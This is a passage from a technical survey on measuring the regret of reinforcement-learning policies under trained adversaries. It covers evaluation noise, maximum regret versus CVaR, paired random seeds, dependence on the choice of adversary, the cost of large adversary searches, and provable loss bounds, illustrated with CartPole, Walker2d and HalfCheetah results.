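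The result reversed for a yes/no summary. Reveron-Fonseca counted an agent as having learned the task if its success passed a threshold at two consecutive checks during training. Replaying the same saved agents changed this verdict for 8 of the 30 runs of the stronger agent, and 76 per cent of the variation in the verdict was evaluation noise. Using three evaluations cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap from 93 to 46. Reporting only whether each adversary "broke" its target could have the same problem, because a regret close to the threshold can fall on either side of it by chance.

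His study also measured a third source of variation, the test mazes. If both agents face the same 64 mazes, the difficulty of the mazes cancels out when comparing them, but not when making a claim about new mazes. For the weaker agent, the sample of 64 mazes alone leaves a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and adding seeds or replays does not reduce it. Starting positions and traffic scenes add the same kind of variation to measurements of regret.

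The Craftax experiment gave a similar result with far more episodes. After 10,240 episodes, the standard error of each model's average return was about 0.19, but the three models' averages had a standard deviation of 0.57. On a real robot arm, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found that four models trained from the same data with the same recipe succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of 10 episodes. Nearly all the difference came from how often the arm failed to start moving.

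Variation between runs can be smaller. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes it as small in four environments for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data. The average variances it reports correspond to standard deviations of 5 to 7 percentage points in success rate, which could still hide a 5-point gap if a researcher trained only a few agents.

Low variation can also mean that every agent fails. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), which divides the variation in scores among tasks, settings, seeds and episodes, cautions that scores vary little between seeds when a method fails uniformly. Likewise, a small standard error for the unlimited CartPole adversary would show only that the regret was near its maximum.

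A handful of runs may be too few even to show how much the runs vary. Tomilin and colleagues ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and computed 95 per cent confidence intervals for smaller numbers of seeds. On average, the interval's half-width was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. But on two of the tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

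*SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 38 did not discuss multiple training runs. It recommends at least 5 runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

### When a fixed-episode average is adequate

A mean over a fixed number of episodes works well for a policy like B, whose regret is about the same every time. It also suits a comparison of long-run average losses, provided the researcher has run many episodes, trained several policies if the claim is about a method, and checked that no small group of episodes dominates the total. For A, 2 per cent of the episodes account for about half of the mean regret. Reveron-Fonseca recommends running a short pilot with repeated evaluations before the main experiment, to find out whether runs, episodes or test environments contribute most to the error.

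If none of N episodes shows a large loss, such losses may still happen, but by the rule of three they could plausibly add at most about 3/N times the largest possible loss to the mean. For a nominal return of 480 and a lowest possible score of zero, that is 14 points after 100 episodes and half a point after 3,000. If two policies differ by 10 points, 14 points is too much to ignore, but half a point is not. This bound requires a known worst score, which simulated robots that can run backwards don't have.

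## Maximum, tail and per-episode regret

Policy A loses 10 points in most episodes and all 480 in one episode out of fifty. Its mean regret of 19.4 does not show the rare large loss. Reporting the maximum regret as well would help, but researchers use "maximum regret" for three different quantities, which can have very different values in the same experiment.

### Three quantities called maximum regret

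Write Δᵢ for the regret of episode i, and mₖ for the average regret that a researcher measures at checkpoint k of adversary training. Then

single-episode maximum = max over episodes i of Δᵢ

training maximum = max over checkpoints k of mₖ

worst-adversary regret = max over adversaries ν of the expected regret under ν

The earlier example of selection bias had 50 checkpoints, each with a true mean regret of 200 and a standard deviation of 200 between episodes. The worst-adversary regret among them is 200. With 100 episodes per checkpoint, the training maximum averages 245. If the regrets are normally distributed, the single-episode maximum over all 5,000 episodes averages about 940.

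A claim of worst-case robustness usually means that no attack within the budget reduces the policy's return by more than a certain amount on average, so the relevant measure is the worst-adversary regret. The single-episode maximum depends on chance as well as the adversary's strength, and selection bias inflates the training maximum. The largest mean among trained adversaries is only a lower bound on the worst-adversary regret. Some operators want a stricter guarantee that no episode will ever lose more than a certain amount. A sample of episodes can disprove this guarantee but cannot prove it.

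Behzadan and Hsu report the "maximum adversarial regret achieved during training" without specifying whether it comes from one episode or an average. Their figures suggest they used both. CartPole returns are always whole numbers. Without a budget, the maximum is 492 for all three CartPole policies, so it probably comes from a single episode. With a budget of five, the reported values include 462.5 and 268.2, which must come from averages.

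*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* reports its main results under the heading "Minimal episodic reward". Each figure is the lowest result over many attackers, though the heading suggests the return of the single worst episode. The result for each attacker is an interquartile mean over 1,000 episodes, which discards the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest. Unusual episodes barely affect this mean, so comparisons between attackers are more stable. But it would give policy A a regret of 10, because the failures all fall in a discarded quarter.

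### The largest regret grows with the number of episodes

Let F(x) be the probability that an episode's regret is at most x. The probability that N independent episodes all have regret of at most x is F(x)ᴺ, which approaches zero as N grows unless F(x) = 1. The maximum regret over the N episodes therefore rises with N towards the largest regret the task allows.

For normally distributed regret, the expected maximum is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean with 20 episodes, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) proves that this gap grows like √(2 ln N) when the number of episodes, N, is large. A million episodes would raise it only to about 4.9.

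Other distributions behave differently. The table compares normal regret with exponential regret, which has a longer upper tail. Both have a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100. The last column shows policy A, whose sample maximum is always either 10 or 480.

| Episodes | Expected maximum, normal | Expected maximum, exponential | Expected maximum, policy A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 387 | 460 | 166 |
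| 100 | 451 | 619 | 418 |
| 1,000 | 524 | 849 | 480 |

A researcher cannot directly compare maxima from samples of different sizes, because a larger sample tends to have a larger maximum. Suppose one policy has a mean regret of 200 and another has 250, both with normally distributed regrets and a standard deviation of 100. If the researcher tests the first on 1,000 episodes and the second on 20, the expected maxima are about 524 and 437, so the better policy looks worse. If the 1,000 regrets are still available, the researcher can draw many random subsets of 20 and average their maxima, which gives a figure comparable with the second policy's maximum.

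A limit on the score also limits the maximum regret, which is probably why all three CartPole policies have the same maximum of 492.

### CVaR, the average over the worst episodes

A quantile, such as the regret that 5 per cent of episodes exceed, does not grow with the sample size in this way. But it can miss rare failures. Policy A fails in only 2 per cent of episodes, so its 95th percentile is 10. Policy B always loses 30, so its 95th percentile is 30, and A looks safer by this measure.

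Banks have the same problem with value at risk, a quantile of their losses. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, point out that value at risk gives the smallest loss among the worst cases and ignores how bad the others are. They recommend the average loss in the worst cases, which they call expected shortfall. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that this equals conditional value at risk (CVaR).

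Let q(u) be the regret that marks off the worst share u of episodes, so that q(0.05) is the 95th percentile. Then

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

To estimate it, a researcher runs N episodes, sorts the regrets from largest to smallest, and averages the first αN of them, rounding αN down to a whole number. For policy A at α = 5 per cent, the worst episodes consist of the 2 per cent that fail and another 3 per cent with a regret of 10:

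CVaR₅% of A = (0.02 × 480 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = 198

CVaR₅% of B = 30

A common shortcut gives the wrong answer here. It averages every episode whose regret is at least the 95th percentile. For policy A that percentile is 10, and all episodes have a regret of at least 10, so the shortcut returns the ordinary mean of 19.4. Acerbi and Tasche's 2001 formula subtracts the surplus episodes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) [E(Δ; Δ ≥ q) − q × (P(Δ ≥ q) − α)]

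Here q is the percentile, and E(Δ; Δ ≥ q) is the average of the regrets after setting those below q to zero. For A this gives (19.4 − 10 × 0.95) / 0.05 = 198. Sorting the episodes by regret and counting off exactly αN of them handles ties automatically.

CVaR can also be written as a minimum over a cut-off s:

CVaR_α = min over s of [s + E(max(Δ − s, 0)) / α]

For A, the best cut-off is 10 and the average excess over it is 0.02 × 470 = 9.4, which again gives 10 + 9.4/0.05 = 198. This form suits training because an algorithm can adjust the policy and the cut-off together.

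The choice of α can reverse a ranking. The table shows how the quantile and the CVaR of policy A change with α, while for policy B both are 30 for every α.

| Worst share α | Quantile of A | CVaR of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 480 | 480 |
| 5% | 10 | 198 |
| 10% | 10 | 104 |
| 50% | 10 | 28.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 19.4 |

Policy A has a higher CVaR than policy B for every α below 47 per cent, and a lower one above that. As α rises past 2 per cent, A's quantile drops from 480 to 10, whereas its CVaR falls gradually. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) prove that CVaR never jumps as α changes, and that the average of the worst αN results converges to the true CVaR even when the estimated quantile does not. At exactly α = 2 per cent, A's estimated quantile would keep switching between 10 and 480 however many episodes the researcher ran.

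### How few episodes carry the estimate

With 100 episodes, the estimate of CVaR at 5 per cent is an average of five numbers. With 20 episodes it is just the single-episode maximum. For policy A with 100 episodes, each total loss in the sample, up to five, raises the estimate by 94 points:

| Total losses among 100 episodes | Probability | Estimated CVaR of A at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 10 |
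| 1 | 27% | 104 |
| 2 | 27% | 198 |
| 3 | 18% | 292 |
| 4 | 9% | 386 |
| 5 or more | 5% | 480 |

The estimate is right in about a quarter of tests. In 13 per cent of tests, A looks safer than B, because the estimate for B is always 30. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error for A is still about 42 points, compared with 2 points for the mean.

The error bound in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) also depends on αN, the number of episodes in the tail. It applies to losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and with 100 episodes and α = 5 per cent it is wider than that whole range, so it guarantees nothing. Guarantees are even harder to obtain for tasks with no lowest score, such as controlling a simulated robot that can run backwards. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) bounds the error of an estimated quantile for any distribution,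 but its bounds for CVaR assume that extreme losses are very rare. A researcher would have to justify that assumption for the robot, and a sample with few extreme losses is poor evidence for it.

Whether to run the worst episodes again depends on what the researcher wants to know. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) measures CVaR over generated environments. It runs each environment ten times, selects the worst share, and runs those again, because some did badly the first time only by chance. This is a good way to find out which environments are hard, but the CVaR of single episodes should come from the original episodes, because bad luck is part of the risk. New runs can still help explain the failures. If policy A's failures happened purely by chance, new runs from the five worst starting positions would have an average regret of about 19.4, and the tail would seem to disappear.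 If the starting positions caused the failures, the regret would stay high.

### Per-episode regret from paired runs

A mean regret needs only two averages, one with the adversary and one without. A maximum or a CVaR needs a regret for each episode, so the researcher has to decide which nominal run to subtract from which attacked run. The usual choice is to run the policy twice from the same starting state and random seed:

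Δᵢ = nominal return with seed i − attacked return with seed i

Nie and colleagues do this for traffic scenes when they train their adversary. One model drives every vehicle except the planner's, and each of those vehicles has a switch that makes it behave as an attacker or as ordinary traffic. The regret of a scene is the planner's score with all the switches off minus its score with the chosen attackers switched on. Turning off one attacker at a time shows how much of the regret depends on that vehicle.

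Pairing makes the mean regret more precise as well. If the nominal and attacked returns have standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁ and a correlation of ρ across seeds, then

Var(Δ) = σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁

The last term appears because a good starting position tends to raise both returns, and the subtraction cancels this shared part. With both standard deviations at 100 and a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 10,000 + 10,000 − 16,000 = 4,000 with pairing and 20,000 without it. Pairing therefore needs a fifth of the episodes for the same precision. A standard error of 6.3 takes 100 paired episodes, or 500 without pairing.

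Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, proves this result for comparisons between simulations. When the two standard deviations are equal, r paired runs give the same precision as r/(1 − ρ) unpaired ones. He trained a simulated government to set taxes with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the government's goal. For one goal, pairing the runs gave a range of −0.052 to −0.027 for the effect of basic income on an index of wealth inequality. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma's seeds fixed entire training runs, so his correlations are not a guide to those between test episodes under attack.

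The gain from pairing is smaller when one return varies much more than the other. If σ₀ is 10 and σ₁ is 100, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance by only 16 per cent. Pairing leaves the variance unchanged if the nominal return is constant, as for a CartPole policy that always reaches 500, or if the adversary always reduces the return to the same value.

Sharma notes that paired runs are less precise than independent ones when their results are negatively correlated. This could happen with a running robot if the starting positions that let it run fastest also made it easiest to trip. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of −0.5, the variance would be 50 per cent higher than without pairing.

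### When runs with the same seed drift apart

The two runs of a pair are identical until the first perturbation. After that, the policy encounters different states and the correlation between the returns falls. Stronger interventions reduce it more. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) shows this in a simulated programme to prevent dangerous bleeding after childbirth. The outcomes of same-seed runs with and without the programme matched more closely when it reached 10 per cent of cases than when it reached 90 per cent. Pairing will therefore usually help less when an adversary causes a large regret than when it causes a small one.

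This divergence is a real effect of the attack, but a second kind comes only from the software. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the program takes the next number whenever it needs one. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give an example from epidemiology. In one run, the program uses the first number to infect person 1, the second to set that person's incubation time, and the third to determine whether person 2 falls ill. In the other run, a vaccine protects person 1, so the program needs no incubation time and uses the second number for person 2. Person 2 may therefore fall ill in only one run, although the vaccine has no effect on them.

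An attacked traffic simulation can have the same problem. If the adversary forces one car off the road, the program stops drawing random numbers for that car, which changes the random behaviour of every other car. CartPole mostly avoids this problem because its simulator uses random numbers only for the starting position, but the problem would still affect a policy that chooses its actions at random.

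Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "car 7, step 40", so that extra or missing draws elsewhere don't change it. Separate generators for the environment and the learner help only partly, because draws can still shift within each. The researcher also has to decide which events in the two runs count as the same. If a different car reaches a junction at step 40 in the attacked run, its driver's random reaction could be labelled by the junction and step or by the car, and neither choice is wrong.

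Their example of a placebo vaccine suggests a way to check that the random draws are matched. The researcher runs an adversary that makes all its usual random draws but changes nothing. Every per-episode regret should then be exactly zero, and any other value means the draws are not matched. Passing the check does not prove that the draws will stay matched under a real attack.

Using different random draws for the runs with and without the adversary does not bias the mean regret, because each run is still a valid sample of its own condition, but it can distort the tail. Suppose a policy earns 500 in half of its episodes and 100 in the other half, depending on the random draws, and the adversary has no effect. If each pair of runs shares the same draws, every regret is zero. If the draws are independent, a quarter of the regrets are 400 and another quarter are −400. The mean is still zero,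 but the CVaR at 5 per cent is 400, which wrongly suggests that the adversary does harm.

On physical hardware exact pairing is impossible, but a bound is still available. Acerbi and Tasche show that the CVaR of a sum is never larger than the sum of the CVaRs. Since regret is the nominal return plus the negative of the attacked return, it follows that

CVaR_α of regret ≤ (average of the highest share α of nominal returns) − (average of the lowest share α of attacked returns)

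This bound holds however the researcher pairs the runs, but it is often loose. In the example above, it gives 400 for an adversary that does nothing. The average of the lowest attacked returns is worth reporting separately because it requires no pairing.

### Negative regrets and the full distribution

Regret can be negative because an attack improves a poor policy. Per-episode regret can also be negative when the attack does harm on average, because the attack changes the course of the episode, sometimes for the better by luck. If per-episode regret is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 63, as in the paired example, it is negative in about 21 per cent of episodes. Without pairing, the standard deviation is 141 and the share rises to 36 per cent. A negative regret in a single episode is therefore weaker evidence that the attack helped than a clearly negative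 mean.

Researchers should keep the negative regret values. Replacing them with zero would make an adversary with no average effect appear to cause a mean regret of 25 points in the paired example and 56 in the unpaired one. It would also make an attack look more damaging when the measurement is noisier.

The simplest way to show everything is a plot with one dot per pair of runs, with the nominal return on one axis and the attacked return on the other. Dots on the diagonal are episodes whose return the adversary did not change, and dots where the attacked return exceeds the nominal return are negative regrets. Policy A would appear as a tight cluster near the diagonal and a few dots at an attacked return of zero, and policy B as a single cluster. A sorted list of regrets works nearly as well and lets a reader compute the maximum, any quantile and any CVaR.

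Published summaries sometimes suggest such a pattern without showing it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* reports a policy for a simulated walking robot that earned 6,129 when undisturbed. Under its most damaging attacker, the interquartile mean was 401, with a standard deviation of 2,097. The standard deviation could hardly be that large unless some episodes earned thousands of points. If those episodes earned the full 6,129 and the rest earned about 401, the attack did almost no damage in roughly one episode in six.

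## How the choice of adversary changes the measured regret

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, a policy for the simulated walking robot Walker2d scored 5,781 points when undisturbed. The strongest adversary of one kind lowered its score by 1,080 points, the strongest of a second kind by 2,045, and the strongest of a third by 4,158. All three could alter each observation by the same amount, but the regret of the same frozen policy still varied almost fourfold with the kind of adversary.

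All three kinds of adversary have to learn before they can attack. Zhang and colleagues' SA-RL adversary directly learns which false observation to show the policy. PA-AD learns which action would hurt the policy most at each step, then computes a small change to the observation that pushes the policy towards that action. Robust SARSA (RS) learns to estimate the policy's Q-values and uses them to find observations that lead to poor actions.

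The Walker2d policy was co-trained with a PA-AD adversary. It lost 2,045 points against newly trained PA-AD adversaries, but twice as many against RS, which was not used in its training.

### Why resistance to one adversary may not carry over to another

A policy can overfit to the perturbations of its training adversary, as Schott and colleagues point out in their survey. The adversary can also be so destructive that the policy learns little. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots the states that a walking robot visited during 50,000 randomly chosen steps of co-training. In many of them, the robot had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed. A policy trained this way gets little practice at recovering from a small push in mid-stride, the kind of perturbation a later adversary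 might use.

Other methods train the policy to keep its actions nearly the same when the observation changes slightly. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* explains that early versions failed against stronger attacks because they lacked a practical way to build an adversary that accounts for long-term reward. In the paper's example, an agent can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. A policy with steady actions may still choose the narrow bridge. An attack that maximizes the change in a single action would have little to exploit, but a learned adversary could cause a small misstep halfway across.

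The evidence that policies resist the kind of adversary they trained with better than other kinds is weaker than the Walker2d example suggests. The study tested two co-training methods, one with SA-RL partners and one with PA-AD partners, on three simulated robots. In five of the six cases, the most damaging adversary was a different kind from the training partner. With three kinds of adversary, chance would produce this result in four of the six cases on average.

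### Freezing the policy and training a fresh adversary

*UACER* (2025) and the later paper by Wu and colleagues, which introduces a method called RACER, both freeze the policy and train an adversary against it, which is the test that co-trained policies need. The researchers first co-train the policy and its training adversary for 200 alternating rounds, and repeat the whole procedure with five random seeds. In both papers, the adversary pushes on the robot's body instead of falsifying observations.

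The two papers share two tasks, Walker-Run and Cheetah-Run, in which a simulated robot has to run, and they report identical figures for the four older co-training methods they compare against. The table gives the average return against the final adversary.

| Method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 229.1 ± 23.9 | 192.5 ± 14.1 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233.3 ± 41.5 | 227.4 ± 54.1 |
| QARL | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 292.9 ± 42.1 |
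| RARL | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 268.1 ± 52.0 |
| RACER | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 310.1 ± 27.0 |
| UACER | 342.0 ± 8.5 | 312.6 ± 30.4 |

UACER's advantage was larger on two other tasks. In a version of CartPole where the policy must first swing the pole up, it scored 334.8 against 111.4 for the next best method. On a hopping task, it scored 96.6 against 15.2. RACER had the highest score on its other two tasks, but on Cartpole-Balance, which has a maximum score of 500, it scored 498.5 against 498.3 for QARL and 497.8 for RARL. The adversary's force on the pole was probably too small to separate the methods.

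*UACER* labels the numbers after the ± signs as standard errors, while Wu and colleagues label them as standard deviations, which are more than twice as large with five runs. QARL's result on the swing-up task, 111.4 ± 189.5, shows that they must be standard deviations, because returns on this task lie between 0 and 500, and five such returns with an average of 111 cannot have a standard error above about 104.

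These results do not give a regret, because neither paper reports the nominal returns of the co-trained policies alongside the attacked ones. RACER's table includes a policy trained by an ordinary algorithm, SAC, which scored 260.9 on Walker-Run but never faced an adversary. Subtracting RARL's attacked return from that score gives 3.2 points, but this difference is between two different policies and does not measure how much return RARL lost under attack.

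It is also unclear whether the final adversary was trained from scratch. The researchers write in one place of training a dedicated adversary against the frozen policy, and in another of continuing to train one. An adversary that continues from co-training starts with strategies that the policy has learned to resist. One trained from scratch avoids this problem but may need more training to become effective. A researcher with enough compute should train both and report the larger regret.

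### 2,328 adversaries per policy

With one fresh adversary trained per policy, the measured regret still depends on that adversary's settings. In September 2026, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* tested this dependence by training 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 RS adversaries against each policy, 2,328 in total. Earlier studies had typically used between 30 and 216. The search grids contain 776 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, and each combination was run with three seeds. Each adversary then attacked its target for 1,000 episodes, 50 for each of 20 random seeds.

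The researchers first checked whether the same adversary settings work against every policy. They trained policies with six defence methods and ran 432 PA-AD adversaries against each. For each defence they listed the most damaging 5 per cent of settings, about 22, and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of settings two lists share divided by the number that appear on either. Two lists of 22 with four settings in common have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarity between defences was low, so the settings that worked best against one defence were usually not among the best against another. A researcher who tunes an adversary on one policy and reuses its settings on a second will probably make the second policy look more robust than it is.

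To study how to summarise so many results, the researchers sorted the returns of five policies under the 432 attacks. One policy never suffered a catastrophic loss, but ranking by either mean or median return put a different policy first, one that collapsed under some of the attacks.

The average return over adversaries depends on the search grid as well as the policy. If someone adds a hundred badly chosen learning rates to the grid, most of the new adversaries will be harmless and the average return will rise. A real attacker needs only one adversary that works. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the lowest return, along with the CVaR over adversaries, which is the average return under the most damaging few per cent of adversaries.

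Which of two policies looks more robust can depend on how many of the worst adversaries are averaged. On Walker2d, the study's own method, Advis, had a higher CVaR than SA-Reg when the average covered the worst 2 per cent of adversaries (about 46) or fewer. Over larger shares, SA-Reg did better. Its lowest return was 401, compared with 2,155 for Advis, but few adversaries pushed it that low. An attacker with time for a full search would do more damage to the SA-Reg policy, while one with only a few attempts might do more damage to the Advis policy.

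The choice among the three kinds of adversary also changed how the policies ranked. Against SA-RL alone, the co-trained Walker2d policy had a return of 4,701 and the Advis policy 2,155. Against RS alone, the co-trained policy had a return of 1,624 and the Advis policy 3,190.

### What the search cost

Andam and colleagues, who ran both studies, break down the computing time. Testing one policy on one robot took 1,382 CPU-hours, of which PA-AD used 935, SA-RL 275 and RS 172. That is about 36 minutes of CPU time per adversary, or just under a day for the full set on a 64-core machine. The September study used 8,292 CPU-hours per robot for six methods, and its companion used 33,168 in total for eight methods on three robots. Neither figure includes the tests used to choose which policies to report.

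Each policy trained for 2 million time steps, while the adversaries used to test it trained for about 4.2 billion in total. SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries trained for 2 million steps each, and most RS adversaries for 1 million.

The researchers tested whether a smaller random search could replace the full grid, drawing 7, 14, 28 and 56 random settings for RS adversaries against a co-trained policy. Larger searches came closer to the grid's results, but none found a stronger attack than the grid did. If only 5 per cent of settings produce a strong adversary, 7 random settings have a 30 per cent chance of including at least one, compared with 76 per cent for 28 settings and 94 per cent for 56. Even the larger searches may miss the single best setting.

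### Low regret with a lower return under attack

The study reports returns, from which regret is easily calculated. The table gives the results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. SA-Reg, Radial, WocaR-RL and Advis add a penalty for fragility to the training objective. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA train the policy together with an adversary, SA-RL and PA-AD respectively. The regrets are for the strongest adversary of each kind.

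| Method | Nominal return | Regret, RS | Regret, SA-RL | Regret, PA-AD | Lowest attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial | 4,053.8 | 25.7 | 16.6 | 20.7 | 4,028.1 |
| Advis | 4,781.1 | 662.3 | 498.7 | 669.9 | 4,111.2 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903.3 | 1,107.6 | 963.3 | 1,106.4 | 3,795.7 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,293.5 | 1,716.8 | 2,359.7 | 2,178.1 | 1,933.8 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,400.8 | 4,427.1 | 5,058.2 | 4,954.0 | 342.6 |
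| WocaR-RL | 5,666.4 | 5,265.0 | 5,755.2 | 5,615.6 | −88.8 |

Radial earns 4,053.8 without an adversary and 4,028.1 with one, a regret of 25.7. Advis falls from 4,781.1 to 4,111.2, a regret of 669.9, which is 26 times as large. Radial therefore ranks better on regret, although Advis earns more in both cases. Radial earns 727 points less than Advis without an adversary, so it has less reward to lose, as with the weak CartPole policy earlier.

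The two attacked returns differ by only 83 points, and the difference depends on the budget. Under RS attacks, Advis beat Radial by 91 points at the full budget of ε = 0.15 and by 609 points at ε = 0.05. Radial's return hardly changed with the budget, while Advis's fell as the budget grew, so Radial might overtake it at a slightly larger ε.

The disagreement is clearer with a later method, RaC-SA, which limits how much return a policy may lose under attack. Andam and colleagues used it to train a policy on HalfCheetah, where the policy's return fell from 4,983.1 to 4,801.8 against the same number of adversaries. Its regret of 181.3 is seven times Radial's, but it earned 774 points more than Radial under attack.

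The returns also vary widely between episodes. Radial's standard deviation is 522 for the nominal return and 533 for the attacked return. With 1,000 independent episodes each, the difference between the average returns has a standard error of about 24 points, so Radial's measured regret of 25.7 is hard to distinguish from zero. Taking the lowest of 2,328 results adds to the uncertainty. If every adversary were harmless and the tests were independent, the lowest average would still fall about 60 points below the true return by chance, which is more than Radial's measured regret.

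For Advis, the strongest RS and PA-AD adversaries had almost the same effect on the typical episode but produced very different spreads. The return was 4,118.8 with a standard deviation of 62 under RS, and 4,111.2 with a standard deviation of 729 under PA-AD. These returns are interquartile means, which hide rare failures. If PA-AD made the robot earn nothing in about 3 per cent of episodes and had the same effect as RS in the rest, the standard deviation would be about 700 and the ordinary mean would fall by more than 100 points, but the interquartile mean would barely change.

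### Adversaries held out from the choice of policy

The researchers used the same adversaries to choose which policies to report. For each method, they trained policies with many settings and discarded those with poor nominal returns. They tested the rest against 20 randomly chosen adversaries, removed the weakest policies, and tested the remaining ones against the full set. They reported the policy that did best against the full set.

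This can favour a policy whose adversaries happened to train badly. Fresh episodes do not remove the error, because the same weak adversaries would fail again. The researcher has to train new adversaries against the chosen policy, with new seeds and ideally new settings, and report the largest regret they cause. These adversaries are held out in the same sense as held-out episodes. A new set as large as the first would take another 1,382 CPU-hours per policy and robot. A smaller set would take less compute but be more likely to miss a strong attack.

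The bias is probably larger for methods with more settings to choose from. The Advis grid has 135 combinations and the Radial grid has at most 72. On HalfCheetah, Advis's 83-point lead is small enough that held-out adversaries could reverse it. A reversal is much less likely on Walker2d, where Advis kept 2,155 points and Radial kept 543.

### One shared adversary or each policy's strongest

Comparing two policies against the same adversary seems fair, since both face identical interference. But an adversary trained against one policy exploits that policy's weaknesses, and may have little effect on the other. Suppose a researcher trains one adversary against policy P and another against policy Q, then tests all four pairings:

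| | Adversary trained against P | Adversary trained against Q |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of P | 300 | 120 |
| Regret of Q | 90 | 280 |

Q looks far more robust than P if both policies face only the first adversary, and P looks far more robust if both face only the second. When each policy faces its own strongest adversary, the regrets are 300 and 280, so the two are about equally robust.

A shared adversary is the right test when the interference would be the same for any policy. A faulty sensor, for example, does not adapt to the policy that reads it. An attacker who cannot observe or query the target may also have to train on a substitute policy and hope that the attack transfers. But if attackers can run the target as often as they like, each policy needs adversaries trained against it.

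Testing each policy against its own adversaries compares two lower bounds on regret. Running the same grid against both policies equalises the search effort, but the grid may suit one policy better. Testing every adversary against both policies, as suggested earlier for the CartPole policies, can expose an adversary that was too weak. This takes more episodes but no more training.

The low overlap between the strongest settings shows that the best way to train an adversary differs between defences. The extra pairings would show whether a trained adversary also works against another policy, which the overlap does not measure.

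### Guaranteed bounds on the loss

Trained adversaries, however many, give only a lower bound on regret, so an upper bound has to come from a proof. Andam and colleagues prove one for adversaries that falsify observations:

J(π) − J(π, ν*) ≤ [2 × max|R| / (1 − γ)²] × average policy shift

Here ν* is the strongest adversary allowed, max|R| is the largest absolute reward, and both returns are discounted. The policy shift at a state is the largest change, from 0 to 1, that a permitted perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities. For a deterministic policy with discrete actions, it is 1 where the adversary can change the action and 0 elsewhere. The average is over the states that the undisturbed policy visits, so a researcher can estimate it without training an adversary.

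The bound can be too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and an average shift of 0.01, it gives

2 × 1 / 0.01² × 0.01 = 200

The discounted return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the regret cannot exceed 100 either, and the bound is twice that. The bound is informative only when the average shift is below 0.005. To guarantee a regret of at most 10, the average shift would have to be at most 0.0005, which means that the adversary could change a definite action in only one of every 2,000 visited states.

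The bound is so loose because of how it is proved. The proof adds two terms, one for the reward lost directly through the changed actions and one for the reward lost by ending up in different states. In the example, these are 2 and 198. The second term is large because the proof has to cover cases where one changed action leads to a long series of bad states. In many tasks a policy can recover, but the formula doesn't account for recovery.

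The bound corrects a constant in an earlier bound by Zhang and colleagues (2020), whose proof omitted a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the first term. In the example, the old constant gives 198.02 instead of 200. The earlier bound also used the largest shift at any state instead of the average. If the adversary could reverse the policy's action in even one state, that bound would be about 19,800 for the same rewards and discount.

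The bound is even weaker for the simulated robots. Their actions are continuous and the final policies in the tests are deterministic, so any perturbation that changes a policy's output, however slightly, counts as a shift of 1.

Andam and colleagues use the bounds mainly as training constraints. With one method, RaC-Radial, they tried to keep the loss on HalfCheetah within 20 per cent of the nominal return. In the test, the policy's return fell from 5,902.8 to 3,727.8 under the SA-RL attack, a loss of 37 per cent. Training used discounted returns and approximations, such as replacing the largest possible reward with the largest one observed, so the 20 per cent target did not guarantee a loss that small in the test.

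Greedy worst-case reward, introduced with Radial in 2021, is a different way to estimate the worst case. At each step of a game, the method computes which actions a permitted perturbation might cause. An exact calculation would follow every path through these actions and keep the lowest final score, but two possible actions at each of 80 steps would give about 10²⁴ paths. The greedy version follows a single path by always taking the possible action that the policy rates lowest.

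The greedy worst-case reward can reveal weaknesses that an attack misses. In the Atari game RoadRunner, a policy trained with the SA-Reg penalty scored 45,870 undisturbed and 44,300 under a PGD attack, for a regret of 1,570. Its greedy worst-case reward was 0, for a regret of 45,870. A policy trained with Radial scored 44,495 undisturbed, 44,445 under the attack, and 45,770 on the greedy measure. The greedy figure is higher than the undisturbed score, but the difference is within the variation expected from 20 episodes.

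Unlike the bound based on policy shift, the greedy measure follows the consequences of each changed action, so it can show that a policy recovers. However, it gives no guarantee. It may overstate the damage because it can include actions that no permitted perturbation would cause, and it may understate the damage because the action that the policy rates lowest does not always start the worst path. The method needs a short list of possible actions at each step, so it does not apply directly to HalfCheetah, where the policy chooses forces from a continuous range.

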